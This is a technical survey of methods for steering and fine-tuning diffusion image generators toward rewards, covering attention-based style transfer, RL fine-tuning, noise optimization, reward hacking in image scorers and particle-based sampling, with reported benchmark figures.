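An image generator can also copy a style without any reward. In its attention layers, each position in the image has a query, a key and a value, which are all lists of numbers. The layer compares a position's query with the keys of other positions, then gives that position an average of their values, weighted by how well each key matches the query. If the layer also includes keys and values from a reference image, the new image picks up the reference's colors and textures.

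As Rout and colleagues describe it, StyleAligned (Hertz et al., 2023) first runs the reference image backward into noise. It then generates the new image alongside the reference, adjusts the new image's attention queries and keys to match the reference's statistics, and shares the reference's keys and values with the new image. InstantStyle, from 2024, injects the reference into only a few layers, through a separately trained add-on called IP-Adapter.

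The values that carry brushwork also carry information about objects, so parts of the reference's subject can appear in the new picture, a problem called content leakage. In one of Rout and colleagues' examples, the reference showed a smartphone, and StyleAligned drew a wine bottle and a book that resembled the phone. In another, a house and its background reappeared in unrelated scenes. RB-Modulation also uses attention to the reference, but it computes attention to the prompt, to the reference and to both together, then averages the three results to keep the reference from overriding the prompt.

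Rout and colleagues asked 155 people to compare images in 100 styles and collected 7,200 answers. The table gives the percentage of answers favoring RB-Modulation, then the percentage favoring its rival. The rest were ties.

| Rival | Overall quality | Match to the style | Match to the prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstantStyle | 51.0 to 39.8 | 55.1 to 38.5 | 53.3 to 39.5 |
| StyleAligned | 66.9 to 24.4 | 65.1 to 27.8 | 64.9 to 29.4 |
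| IP-Adapter | 85.0 to 8.1 | 75.1 to 20.1 | 87.2 to 8.3 |

RB-Modulation's lead over InstantStyle is moderate. RB-Modulation ran on a recent base model, Stable Cascade, while the other methods ran with their own default settings, so part of the difference may come from the base model. All of these methods took less than a minute per image. StyleDrop, which fine-tunes the model, required about five minutes of training for each style.

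Automatic measures can give higher scores to images with leakage, because an image that copies the reference's content, such as a house, resembles the reference more. IP-Adapter scored 0.89 and RB-Modulation 0.68 for similarity to the reference, measured with the image-recognition network DINO, even though people strongly preferred RB-Modulation.

Le, Tran and colleagues (2026), in *TRACE*, try to remove the content from the reference before using it. They take a set of images that show the same subjects in many styles and model CLIP's description of each one as a sum:

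description = overall average + effect of the subject + effect of the style + remainder

TRACE uses the fitted subject effects to identify which directions in CLIP's embedding space carry content. For a new reference, it subtracts 60% of the embedding's component along those directions. It then computes attention with and without the cleaned style and adds the difference to the image's features, so the style supplements the content instead of replacing it.

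Le and colleagues tested this by applying 15 styles to 13 existing pictures. They compared TRACE with the two methods based on optimal control and with InstantStyle, StyleID and AttenST, which inject features from the reference image. Higher is better in the first two columns and lower in the third.

| Method | Style similarity (CSD) | Content kept (DINO) | Leakage |
|---|---|---|---|
| StyleID | 45.0 | 60.8 | 26.4 |
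| AttenST | 42.9 | 62.1 | 25.7 |
| InstantStyle | 39.5 | 45.1 | 32.0 |
| TRACE | 34.9 | 65.5 | 21.6 |
| RB-Modulation | 18.4 | 75.2 | 14.5 |
| Trajectory control | 16.9 | 70.8 | 19.9 |

Methods with more style generally have more leakage, and TRACE lies in the middle. The two exceptions are InstantStyle, which has the most leakage but not the most style, and RB-Modulation, which has slightly more style than trajectory control but less leakage. Style and leakage also rise and fall together across TRACE's own settings. Style similarity falls from 53.0 with no content removed to 26.8 with all of it removed, and leakage falls from 34.1 to 17.6. When Le and colleagues doubled a fixed guidance strength, TRACE scored 42.2 for style and 24.0 for leakage, close to AttenST's 42.9 and 25.7, so its advantage over the best earlier method is small at equal strength of style.

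RB-Modulation's low style score is surprising, because it steers by the same descriptor the test uses and won on style in its own user study. But participants in that study judged images generated from text prompts, while Le and colleagues restyled existing pictures, so success at one task may not carry over to the other. Some styles also can't be separated from shape, and Le and colleagues acknowledge that a reference with strong structural patterns can still distort the subject's pose or outline.

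### Rewards that pull in different directions

A user may want a certain style, a certain face and a certain layout at once. The usual approach is to add the rewards and follow the sum of their gradients. This can work well when the rewards concern different things. For example, Bansal and colleagues combined an inpainting mask, a classifier and a segmentation network to place a realistic dog in a chosen region.

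Gradients that point in opposite directions cancel, and the image may settle on a compromise that looks like neither goal. Yu and colleagues measure the disagreement as 1 − cos φ, where φ is the angle between two gradients. It is 0 if they point the same way, 1 at right angles and 2 if they are opposed. The researchers derive an upper limit on the distance between the images that approximate guidance produces and the tilted distribution. One part of the limit is proportional to

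G(G − 1) × (average of 1 − cos φ)

where G is the number of rewards. Going from two rewards to five, with the same average disagreement, makes this part ten times as large. An upper limit does not prove that the actual error grows as fast, but it does suggest where to spend extra computation.

Their method does so by training a small additional network to estimate the correct guidance. The sampler mostly uses the low-compute approximation where the gradients agree and relies more on the trained network where they conflict. The base model stays frozen, but the developer has to train the small network for the chosen rewards, which is less convenient than using any scorer as it is. Yu and colleagues report that the method preserved a person's identity 25.4% better in image editing.

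## From 2023: retraining on rewards, and reusing retrained models

Fine-tuning on a reward can target the same tilted distribution as steering, but it changes the model's weights, so the model still generates images at its usual speed afterwards.

### Denoising as a sequence of decisions

Reinforcement learning makes good outputs more probable, which requires calculating how probable each output was. This can't be done directly for a diffusion model's finished image, because countless paths through the noise could have produced it. *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning* (Black, Janner and colleagues, 2023) avoids this problem by treating each denoising step as a decision. Each decision selects the next image x_{t−1} based on the prompt, the time and the noisy image x_t, and the reward arrives only when the image is finished. With SDE sampling, each step draws x_{t−1} from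 a bell curve centred on a value that the network predicts, so the step's probability has a simple formula.

Their method, denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO), generates a batch of images, scores them and changes the weights θ in the direction

E[r(x_0) · Σ_t ∇_θ log p_θ(x_{t−1} | x_t)]

This is called a policy gradient. Black and colleagues first subtract the prompt's average reward from each image's reward. If an image scored above the average, the update moves the network's prediction at every step toward the step the sampler took. Otherwise, it moves the prediction away from that step. The method doesn't require the reward's gradient, so they could use rewards such as the size of the image file after compression.

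Another experiment had a vision-language model, LLaVA, describe each image, and measured how closely the description matched the prompt. Stable Diffusion 1.4 had never succeeded at "a dolphin riding a bike", so training on that prompt alone would have had no successes to reinforce. It improved because the researchers trained on many animals and activities together. Steering one image at a time can't transfer improvements from other prompts in this way. But training also had the unintended effect of making nearly all the images more cartoon-like. When prompts specified a number of animals, training led the model to write the number on the image, such as "sixx ttutttas" above eight turtles.

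DPOK (Fan, Watkins and colleagues, 2023) adds a KL penalty to the policy gradient to keep the fine-tuned model close to the pretrained one. The divergence between the two models' finished images is as hard to compute as the images' probabilities, so DPOK penalizes the sum of the divergences at each step, which Fan and colleagues prove is never smaller. Black and colleagues ran DDPO without a penalty on DPOK's four test prompts, and it scored higher than DPOK's published results after 20,000 images. But by 25,000 images, training on ImageReward had begun to lower the aesthetic score for "four wolves in the park".

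### Training with gradients or with pairs

A policy gradient does not use information about how the reward depends on the pixels. If the reward is differentiable, the developer can backpropagate its gradient through the sampler to the weights. Clark, Vicol and colleagues (2023) call this method DRaFT in *Directly Fine-Tuning Diffusion Models on Differentiable Rewards*. DRaFT scores finished images, so it avoids the problem guidance has with scoring blurry averages.

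Sending the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps used a lot of memory, and the gradients sometimes became enormous. Sending it back through only the last step gave the best reward for the compute. The same weights run at every step, so the update still affects the whole process. On the LAION aesthetic score, DRaFT was over 200 times faster than DDPO, but all the methods eventually produced nearly identical high-scoring pictures. AlignProp, also from 2023, sends the reward's gradient through the whole diffusion process, according to *Alignment and Safety of Diffusion Models via Reinforcement Learning and Reward Modeling* (2025).

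Diffusion-DPO, which Wallace and colleagues introduced in 2023, needs neither a reward model nor new images during training. For a model that matches the tilted distribution, the reward equals α log(p_tuned(x)/p_base(x)) plus a constant. The constant cancels in the Bradley–Terry formula, so the developer can put the log-ratios directly into the formula and train the model to make people's recorded choices probable. The image probabilities are unavailable, so Diffusion-DPO uses denoising errors instead. Training pushes the model to improve on the base model's noise predictions more for the chosen image than for the rejected one.

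According to Jin, Qiu and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Alignment Control for Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning Guidance*, this substitution can hurt performance. In their tests, tuning Stable Diffusion 1.5 this way raised its average PickScore only from 20.03 to 20.39 and its aesthetic score from 5.51 to 5.61.

### Comparing images in groups

Group Relative Policy Optimization (GRPO) came from language models. In 2025, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Flow-GRPO*, adapted it to flow models. For each prompt, the model generates 24 images, and each one gets an advantage:

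advantage = (its reward − the group's average) / the group's standard deviation

If one image in a group of four gets a reward of 1 and the others get 0, its advantage is 1.73 and each of the others has an advantage of −0.58. A policy gradient then uses these advantages in place of the raw rewards. If every image fails, all the advantages are zero and the model learns nothing from that prompt. In the harbour example, if only woodblock prints were rewarded, 79% of groups of 24 images would have no success, so training also has difficulty when the rewarded images are rare.

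Flow models normally generate images by following an ODE, which has no random steps that training could make more or less probable, so Liu and colleagues trained with the equivalent SDE. They also cut sampling during training from 40 steps to 10. This made the images visibly worse, but comparisons within each group were still informative, and training ran over four times as fast.

Flow-GRPO raised the GenEval score of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium from 0.63 to 0.95, and its accuracy at rendering text from 59% to 92%. The GenEval score overstates the model's general ability, because GenEval's own program supplied the reward and the training prompts used GenEval's templates. Although training covered only counts from two to four, accuracy at five or six objects also rose, from 13% to 48%.

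The KL penalty barely changed the rewarded score, but it helped preserve image quality and variety. With GenEval as the reward, the model reached 0.95 with or without the penalty, but a separate measure of image quality fell from 4.07 to 2.77 without it and only to 4.01 with it. With PickScore as the reward, removing the penalty did not reduce quality, but the model then produced almost the same picture from different starting noises.

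Xue, Wu and colleagues (2025) developed a similar method, *DanceGRPO*, that omits the penalty by default. They compared it with earlier methods on Stable Diffusion 1.4, training on each reward separately. ReFL, from the ImageReward team, is closely related to DRaFT and scores the denoiser's estimate late in sampling.

| Training method | HPS v2.1 score | CLIP score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.239 | 0.363 |
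| DPO | 0.241 | 0.367 |
| DDPO | 0.297 | 0.381 |
| ReFL | 0.357 | 0.418 |
| DanceGRPO | 0.365 | 0.421 |

These are the scores each method trained on, so they measure how well it optimizes. ReFL comes close to DanceGRPO when a gradient is available. On FLUX, training on HPS v2.1 alone raised that score from 0.304 to 0.372 but lowered GenEval from 0.659 to 0.561. Adding CLIP as a second reward gave 0.343 on HPS v2.1 and 0.687 on GenEval.

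*Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* (2026) describes rapid growth in this line of research since mid-2025. It also points to the unsolved problem of determining which denoising steps were responsible for a single score given at the end.

### Textual inversion, DreamBooth and LoRA

A user who has a few pictures of a style, or of their own dog, can train on them without a reward. Textual inversion, from Gal and colleagues in 2022, freezes the network and learns one new word vector that makes it reproduce the pictures. The file is tiny, but the vector can only produce what the network can already draw. DreamBooth, from Ruiz and colleagues the same year, changes the network's weights so that a rare word means the user's dog. It also trains on the base model's own pictures of ordinary dogs, so that the word "dog" keeps its old meaning.

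Low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which began as a method for language models in 2021, makes weight changes small enough to share. It leaves a layer's weight matrix W as it is and adds the product of two thin matrices:

output = Wx + BAx

A layer with 2,000 inputs and 2,000 outputs has 4 million weights. If B and A have an inner dimension of 32, as in Flow-GRPO, together they have 128,000. LoRA works with DreamBooth and every reward method above. Clark and colleagues found that scaling down BA gave results between those of the base and tuned models, and that adding the BA products from two rewards combined their effects.

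### When training pays for itself

If training takes C seconds of compute and steering adds s seconds to each image, training uses less compute overall after C/s images. Black and colleagues report that DDPO took about 4 hours to train on 50,000 images using 32 of Google's TPU v4 chips, so C is 128 chip-hours, or about 461,000 chip-seconds. They also report that Universal Guidance took almost 2 minutes per image on an Nvidia A100, compared with 4 seconds for ordinary generation, so s is about 116 seconds. If the two chips were equally fast, the break-even point would be about 4,000 images.

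Training also gave a higher aesthetic score. For the prompt "wolf", guidance raised the score from 5.95 to 6.14, while DDPO reached 6.63 after 20,000 training images. Stopping there would lower the break-even point to about 1,600. However, this comparison covers one prompt, and the guidance used settings meant for style transfer.

The number of images needed to offset the compute used in training varies greatly with the methods compared. If DRaFT's 200-fold advantage applies to compute as well, training on a differentiable reward needs no more than about 20 images. DDPO needs about 115,000 when compared with a steering method that only doubles the usual 4 seconds per image. Larger models raise C. Liu and colleagues trained on 24 A800 GPUs, and Xue and colleagues used 32 H800s for FLUX. If steering adds 30 seconds per image, it takes 69,000 images to offset each day of training on 24 GPUs.

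These counts assume one reward and one base model, and a developer must repeat the training counted in C when either changes. Training is clearly the better choice for a company with millions of users and one fixed idea of a good picture. It usually isn't for one person's taste or a single reference painting, unless it is as quick as DRaFT's. Someone who downloads an already tuned model skips the training counted in C, and can reuse that training in two further ways.

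### Adjusting a tuned model's strength

A tuned model has a fixed temperature, set by the KL penalty during training. Reinforcement Learning Guidance (RLG), from Jin and colleagues, lets the user change it afterwards by running the base and tuned models together at every step:

velocity = base + w (tuned − base)

This is classifier-free guidance with the tuned model in place of the prompted prediction. At w = 0 it gives the base model, at w = 1 the tuned one, and above 1 it exaggerates what training changed. If the tuned model has reached the tilted distribution, then

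p_base^(1−w) · p_tuned^w ∝ p_base · exp(w r/α)

which is the tilted distribution at temperature α/w. The user needs neither the reward nor its gradient.

Jin and colleagues tried this on the version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium that Flow-GRPO had tuned to render text:

| w | Text accuracy | Aesthetic score |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 54.3% | 5.40 |
| 0.4 | 78.5% | 5.28 |
| 1 | 88.6% | 5.20 |
| 1.6 | 91.0% | 5.13 |
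| 2.8 | 93.0% | 5.00 |

Someone who cares more about looks can choose w = 0.4 and keep most of the gain in accuracy. Gains above w = 1 are smaller. On GenEval, the best setting raised the score only from 93.2% to 94.4%, and it required running two models instead of one.

The temperature argument holds exactly only for finished images. At time t, the ratio of the tuned model's distribution to the base model's is proportional to exp(v_t/α), so ideal training stores the value function in the weights. RLG raises that ratio to the power w, which repeats classifier-free guidance's error of averaging first and tilting afterwards. At the halfway stage of the harbour example, with a model tuned at α = 1 and w = 2, the correct tilt at α = 0.5 gives the flat blur a probability of 0.82, but squaring the ratio gives 0.64. Jin and colleagues acknowledge this problem, and also that GRPO's best solution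 isn't the tilted distribution, so for models tuned with GRPO, w is better understood as an adjustable strength than as an exact temperature.

### From a small tuned model to a large one

Xie, Zhang and Gong (2026), in *Test-Time Weak-to-Strong Alignment*, apply the same difference to another model. Their method, AlignGraft, takes a small model before and after tuning and uses the pair to steer a larger one that nobody has tuned for the reward:

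velocity = large + w (small tuned − small base)

The subtraction removes what the two small models share, including their weaknesses, and leaves what training changed. The target is the large model's distribution multiplied by (p_small tuned / p_small base)^w. All three models must share a latent space and noise schedule so that their velocities at x_t are comparable.

The researchers used Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium, with 2.5 billion parameters, and its Flow-GRPO versions to steer the 8-billion-parameter Large. With the GenEval pair at w = 2, Large's GenEval score rose from 0.68 to 0.90 overall and from 0.28 to 0.91 on position. The tuned Medium scored 0.93 by itself, so a user who only wants correct counts and positions could run that instead. The case for the transfer is stronger on preferences, where the PickScore pair raised Large's HPS v2.1 score from 0.307 to 0.336, above the tuned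 Medium's 0.332.

The method also worked between two FLUX models of equal size, raising the second model's HPS v2.1 score by 70% as much as training had raised the first's. With these models, the sampler runs three full-sized models at each step, which roughly triples the compute. For Stable Diffusion 3.5, the increase is about 60% if compute grows in proportion to parameters.

The small pair's value function applies to the images that the small model would make from x_t, but the large model might finish the same noisy image differently. Xie and colleagues therefore expect the transfer to work only where the two models' distributions overlap. Preference and GenEval scores peaked at w between 2 and 4. At higher w, the PickScore pair produced gaudy colors and the GenEval pair put objects on plain white backgrounds.

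## From 2023: optimizing the starting noise, and reward hacking

Fine-tuning changes the weights so that most starting noises lead to higher-reward images. Noise optimization keeps the weights and looks for a better starting noise. Under an ODE sampler, the noise z and the prompt completely determine the image, so the whole frozen generator, with all its denoising steps and its decoder, is one function G(z). If the reward is differentiable, a computer can improve z by repeating

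z ← z + η ∇_z r(G(z))

where η is the step size. Each round generates a complete image, scores it, works backward to find how each number in the noise affected the score, and moves the noise slightly in the direction that raises it.

The reward is computed on a finished image, G(z), in which the car is either red or blue, so the purple car that caused trouble for guidance does not arise. But the update moves z toward the highest reward it can reach. It has no temperature and does not target the tilted distribution, and only the number of rounds and any added penalty limit how far it goes.

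### From 20 minutes to 20 seconds per image

To compute the gradient, software normally stores the network's internal results from every denoising step. In *End-to-End Diffusion Latent Optimization Improves Classifier Guidance*, Wallace, Gokul and colleagues (2023) estimate that this needs nearly a terabyte of memory for 50 steps. Their method, DOODL, avoids this by using a sampler whose steps can be reversed exactly. The sampler carries two copies of the noisy image and updates each one using the network's prediction for the other. When working backward to compute the gradient, DOODL recomputes the earlier images from the later ones, so memory no longer grows with the number of steps.

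After each round, DOODL rescales the noise to its original length. Gaussian noise made of d numbers nearly always has a length close to √d, which is 128 for the 16,384 numbers in a Stable Diffusion 1 latent. The network was trained on very little noise that is much longer or shorter.

Wallace and colleagues compared DOODL with guidance through the denoiser's average image. When a bird species classifier supplied the reward, DOODL improved FID by 3.2%, while guidance worsened it by 6.1%. When the reward was similarity to a photograph of a particular dog, labelers judged that 14% of DOODL's images showed that dog in the requested setting, compared with 1% for guidance. The two methods nearly tied on aesthetics (48% of comparisons favored DOODL and 45% favored guidance), partly because DOODL was more likely to warp the content.

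*Inference-Time Alignment of Diffusion Models with Direct Noise Optimization* (Tang, Peng and colleagues, 2024) used gradient checkpointing, which stores only a few intermediate results and recomputes the rest during the backward pass. This reduced memory use to between 15 and 20 gigabytes. The paper's method, Direct Noise Optimization (DNO), also uses the SDE and adjusts the fresh noise at every step along with the starting noise. With 50 steps, it has about 50 times as many numbers to adjust. Since a suitable choice of fresh noise reproduces any ODE path, the highest reachable reward can't be lower than under the ODE. In the paper's tests, the reward also rose faster.

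They optimized Stable Diffusion 1.5 for each of three rewards separately:

| Method | Time per image | LAION aesthetic score | HPSv2 | PickScore |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary generation | 2 seconds | 5.37 | 0.278 | 21.11 |
| Best-of-N | 10 minutes | 6.53 | 0.298 | 22.09 |
| DNO | 1 minute | 5.75 | 0.285 | 21.25 |
| DNO | 3 minutes | 7.20 | 0.303 | 23.17 |
| DNO | 5 minutes | 8.59 | 0.324 | 25.13 |

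Using 20 denoising steps instead of 50 allowed more rounds per minute and raised the one-minute aesthetic score to 6.77. For rewards whose gradient can't be computed, such as the size of a compressed file, Tang and colleagues estimated it by making several small changes to the noise and comparing the resulting scores. They used the exact gradient for the generator.

Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, cut the cost much further by choosing generators that make an image in a single step. The gradient then passes through the network once per round, so it can't explode or vanish over a long chain. ReNO runs 50 rounds and returns the highest-scoring image it has seen. Its reward is a weighted sum of ImageReward, HPSv2, PickScore and CLIP, which makes it harder for a flaw in one scorer to dominate. Instead of rescaling the noise, it adds a term that is largest when the noise has the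 usual length:

K(z) = (d − 1) log ‖z‖ − ‖z‖²/2

With CLIP as the only reward, ReNO took 10 seconds and 10 gigabytes of memory per image, while DOODL took 20 minutes and 40 gigabytes. ReNO also raised the CLIP score four times as much as DOODL did, though the two methods ran on different base models. With all four rewards, ReNO takes 20 to 50 seconds and 15 to 50 gigabytes, depending on the generator.

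ReNO raised the GenEval score of SD-Turbo from 0.49 to 0.62 and that of FLUX-schnell from 0.64 to 0.72. The position scores improved little, from 0.07 to 0.12 for SD-Turbo and from 0.18 to 0.21 for FLUX-schnell. Eyring and colleagues suspect that the reward models are the bottleneck, since different generators ended up with similar scores. In a user study, people chose SD-Turbo's optimized images over its ordinary ones 77% of the time. The optimized images also varied more from one starting noise to another.

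### The missing fly and the black picture

Reward hacking means raising the score while the image gets worse by the standard the score was meant to measure. In the definition Ba and colleagues use, scores increase while people judge the images to be of lower quality or to contain undesirable patterns. (An image can also overshoot its goal when the reward is perfect, but that is an error in the sampling.)

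Tang and colleagues distinguish two types of reward hacking. In one, a shortcut in the reward lets the image score high while looking almost the same as before. In the other, the image is no longer one the base model would normally make. When they prompted Stable Diffusion 1.5 for a black duck and rewarded average pixel brightness, the duck was white after 50 rounds of optimization.

The attractive picture that was missing its fly came from DNO, when Zhai and colleagues used it to raise the LAION aesthetic score. When they also tried rewarding darkness, a prompt for a white cat produced an almost completely black image with no cat. Rewarding small compressed files made a blue pig fade into a nearly blank picture.

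The darkness score correctly rated the black image as dark, but it didn't measure whether the image showed the cat the user also wanted. A learned scorer can fail in a different way, by giving inaccurate scores for the quality it is meant to measure. *Spectral Evolution Search* (2026) reports that existing reward models are oversensitive to fine texture. When DNO raises PickScore, it adds unnatural noise patterns to the texture instead of changing what the picture shows.

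### Why close noise can give a distant image

Controlling the length of the noise is not enough to prevent this. Tang and colleagues built noise by repeating one quarter four times, which keeps the length about right, but Stable Diffusion produced a poor image from it. They also tried all-zero noise, and the image contained nothing recognizable. The Gaussian's density is highest at that point, but a random draw almost never lands near it.

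DNO therefore has an optional penalty for patterns. To compute it, DNO shuffles the numbers in the noise, groups them into pairs, and checks that the pairs average to about zero and that the two members of a pair are uncorrelated. In equally bright images, a black rabbit stayed blacker with the penalty than without it. But Zhai and colleagues still found reward hacking in their DNO runs, which used this penalty.

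Noise can pass every such test and still lead to a very different picture from the one the optimization started with. Zhai and colleagues show examples in which a tiny change to the starting noise greatly altered the image. They also give a proof with a single number in place of an image, where each step multiplies the number by θ > 1 and adds fresh noise with standard deviation σ. After many steps, the divergence between the results of two starting values z_1 and z_2 is approximately

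(θ² − 1)(z_1 − z_2)² / (2σ²)

If the starting values differ by 0.1 and σ = 1, the divergence is 0.001 for θ = 1.1 but 50 for θ = 100. So no distance between noises guarantees similar results for every generator. The proof doesn't show that real image generators have a large θ, and the example images are better evidence on that point.

Zhai and colleagues' method, MIRA, puts the penalty on the images instead. If z_init is the noise before optimization, the aim is to maximize

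r(x_0) − β KL(p(x_0 | z) ‖ p(x_0 | z_init))

where β sets the strength of the penalty. This divergence is as hard to compute as the one in DPOK, so they replace it in four steps:

1. Like DPOK, MIRA penalizes the divergence between whole denoising paths, which is never smaller.
2. If the bell curve for an SDE step has mean μ_t and standard deviation σ_t, the step's log-probability is −‖x_t − μ_t‖²/(2σ_t²) plus a constant.
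3. The slope of this log-probability is s_t = −(x_t − μ_t)/σ_t², so the log-probability also equals −σ_t²‖s_t‖²/2 plus the same constant. MIRA uses the model's score as an approximation to s_t.
4. Subtracting the log-probability under z_init from the one under z cancels the constants and leaves

½ E[Σ_t σ_t² (‖s(x_t | z_init)‖² − ‖s(x_t | z)‖²)]

β absorbs the factor of ½. The published algorithm links the new image to the original less tightly than this formula suggests, because MIRA computes the first sum once, from a separate run with z_init, and then holds it fixed. The first sum therefore has no gradient, and the penalty only discourages changes to the noise that would shrink the second sum. Zhai and colleagues leave the accuracy of the approximation to future work, and the evidence for MIRA is mainly experimental.

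### Lower scores, better pictures

Zhai and colleagues tested MIRA on Stable Diffusion 1.5 and SDXL with 50 optimization rounds per image, each with 100 denoising steps. Classifier-free guidance runs the network twice per step, so each image takes 10,000 forward evaluations, plus backpropagation through all of them. An ordinary image from the same sampler takes 200 evaluations, and ReNO's 50 rounds on a one-step model take 50. MIRA takes about 5 minutes per image on an A100, the same as DNO in Zhai and colleagues' tests.

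The results below use 45 prompts, each naming an animal, with the aesthetic score as the reward. CMMD here measures the distance from 900 images that the base model generated for the same prompts.

| Method | Aesthetic score | CLIP score | CMMD |
|---|---|---|---|
| DNO | 9.04 | 22.96 | 0.281 |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 25.96 | 0.063 |

In the human study, 100 volunteers saw pairs of these images and chose the one they would rather get for the prompt. If they chose neither or both, each side got half a point. MIRA won 80.3% against DNO, although DNO's images scored 3.4 points higher on average. GPT-4o, acting as a judge, preferred MIRA's images to unsteered ones in 60% of comparisons but DNO's in only 42%, so by that measure DNO's large rise in score had not improved its images.

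The 80.3% figure comes from conditions that favor reward hacking, because the aesthetic predictor scores images without using the prompt. In a second study, on SDXL with HPSv2 as the reward, MIRA's win rate against DNO was only 55.75%. On SDXL-Turbo, its win rate against ReNO was 63.35%.

MIRA also avoids damage partly by changing little. It raised the aesthetic score by just 0.28 over ordinary generation, while the best of 50 ordinary images scored 6.11 and took under two minutes. When both methods had equal time, GPT-4o preferred MIRA's image to the best-of-50 image on 24 of the 45 prompts, close to an even split. DAS, which runs several particles at once, beat MIRA on 28 of the 45. For brightness and darkness, where hacking is easiest, MIRA won at least 73% of the time against every method in this comparison.

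### Detecting reward hacking

One way to check for reward hacking is to score the images with a second model that wasn't used in the optimization. If the first score rises and the second falls, the image has probably gained something that raises only the first score. Eyring and colleagues left out each of ReNO's four rewards in turn and measured the omitted reward afterwards. On SD-Turbo, the omitted score rose for 80% of images when it was CLIP, 90% for ImageReward, 91% for PickScore and 95% for HPSv2.

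This is good evidence against hacks that work on only one scorer, but weaker evidence against faults that scorers share. HPSv2 and PickScore both started from the same kind of CLIP network. If both gave higher scores to attractive faces, for example, making faces more attractive would raise both scores. Ba and colleagues still count ReNO among the methods that suffer from reward hacking. GenEval's object detector is a narrower but more independent check, because it was not trained on preferences.

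Asking people comes closest to the definition, but it is slow and their answers depend on what they are asked. A language model is faster, but its instructions can determine the result. Zhai and colleagues told GPT-4o to avoid images with overly vibrant colors, extreme sharpening or a completely black or white frame. These faults are typical of DNO's images, so the human study is stronger evidence for MIRA than the GPT-4o evaluation.

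Distance from the base model's images can be measured without a judge. However, an image that steering never changed would easily pass this test, and a successfully steered one might fail. In the harbour example, 90% of the base model's images are photographs, so a set of excellent woodblock prints would be far from them. A large distance is a reason to look at the images, but it is only weak evidence that they are bad.

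Measuring how plausible the noise is can help detect reward hacking early. In the black-duck run, Tang and colleagues' measure of this plausibility fell to nearly zero at about round 20, when the duck had started to look blue. A developer could stop there and keep an earlier image.

### Predicting good noise in one pass

Even 20 seconds is a long wait when the generator itself takes 0.2 seconds. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2025), in *Noise Hypernetworks*, trained a network f to predict the improvement to the noise directly. The sampler draws z, computes z + f(z), and gives the result to the frozen generator. The network is a copy of the generator with a LoRA add-on, and training minimizes

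½‖f(z)‖² − r(G(z + f(z)))

The target is the tilted distribution at α = 1. If the noise follows the Gaussian reweighted by exp(r(G(z))), the images that G makes from it follow the base distribution reweighted by exp(r(x)). The first term approximates the divergence between the new noise distribution and the Gaussian. The approximation is accurate only if f changes slowly with z. For noise of 16,384 numbers, the error is guaranteed to be at most 0.8 if f changes at most 1% as fast as z, and at most 88 if f changes up to 10% as fast.

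Despite MIRA's argument, a bound on the noise is useful here because it applies to whole distributions. Passing two distributions through the same generator can never increase the divergence between them. Zhai and colleagues' proof concerns two individual noises, and a generator can increase the distance between those.

The network used ReNO's four rewards and about 70,000 training prompts. The table gives GenEval scores, with the time per image in seconds.

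| Generator | Ordinary | Noise hypernetwork | Best-of-N | ReNO |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SD-Turbo | 0.49 (0.2) | 0.57 (0.3) | 0.60 (10) | 0.63 (20) |
| SANA-Sprint | 0.70 (0.2) | 0.75 (0.3) | 0.79 (15) | 0.81 (30) |
| FLUX-schnell | 0.68 (0.7) | 0.72 (0.9) | n/a | 0.76 (40) |

The hypernetwork keeps about half of ReNO's gain at close to the generator's normal speed. Best-of-N gets about four-fifths of the gain in half of ReNO's time, without gradients. Much of ReNO's gain on this benchmark therefore comes from trying many images and keeping a good one.

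Like a fine-tuned model, the hypernetwork must be retrained for each new mix of rewards, so the reward cannot be changed from one image to the next. But the hypernetwork seems less prone to reward hacking. When Eyring and colleagues fine-tuned SANA-Sprint itself with LoRA on the same four rewards, its GenEval score fell from 0.70 to 0.67 with one denoising step and from 0.73 to 0.62 with four. With the hypernetwork, the four-step score rose to 0.77.

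## From 2023: running several candidates and dropping the weak ones

Best-of-N needs only a base model and a way to score finished images, and it captured about four-fifths of ReNO's gain on GenEval. If each image has a 5% chance of being correct, and the reward scores correct images highest, best-of-N returns a correct image with probability 1 − 0.95^N. This is 64% for N = 20 and 95% for N = 59. If the chance per image falls to 1%, reaching 95% takes 299 tries.

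With 40 denoising steps per image, 59 tries take 2,360 steps, and about 95% of those steps produce images that nobody wants. Because the early steps fix the layout, a scorer can often detect a misplaced cup long before the image is finished. Particle methods therefore score several half-finished images side by side, stop the weak ones and use the freed computation to continue the strong ones in more than one way.

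### One round of resampling

Most of these methods adapt sequential Monte Carlo (SMC), a statistical technique older than diffusion models. It repeats three operations until the images are finished:

1. **Propose.** Each particle takes one or more denoising steps with fresh random noise.
2. **Score.** The sampler estimates what each particle could become, usually by applying the reward to the denoiser's average image. The particle's weight is exp((new score − old score)/α).
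3. **Resample.** The sampler draws a new set of the same size from the current particles, with replacement, and picks each one with probability proportional to its weight.

Suppose four particles reach their first check at α = 1, with all the old scores set to zero:

| Particle | Score | Weight | Probability per draw | Expected copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.0 | 1.00 | 0.08 | 0.3 |
| B | 0.5 | 1.65 | 0.13 | 0.5 |
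| C | 1.0 | 2.72 | 0.21 | 0.9 |
| D | 2.0 | 7.39 | 0.58 | 2.3 |

Four draws might give D, D, C and B. Particle A is dropped, and a second copy of D takes its place. The two copies start out identical but gradually diverge because they receive different noise from then on. Because the draws are random, D disappears in 3% of rounds and takes all four places in 11%.

Suppose that at the next check, the score of one copy of D falls from 2.0 to 1.6 while C's rises from 1.0 to 1.5. The copy of D gets a weight of exp(−0.4) = 0.67, and C gets exp(0.5) = 1.65. C gets the larger weight despite its slightly lower score because D's earlier score was already counted when D was given an extra copy.

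### TDS, SVDD and Demon

The Twisted Diffusion Sampler (TDS), from 2023, changed how particles move. As Singhal, Horvitz and colleagues (2025) describe it in *A General Framework for Inference-time Scaling and Steering of Diffusion Models*, TDS adds a reward gradient to every proposed step, much as DPS does, so particles head toward high reward before the sampler weighs them. If q is the guided step and r̂ is the reward of the denoiser's average image, the weight becomes

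exp((r̂(x_s) − r̂(x_t))/α) · p_base(x_s | x_t) / q(x_s | x_t)

The ratio at the end corrects for the guidance. If guidance made a move twice as likely as it is under the base model, the particle gets half the weight.

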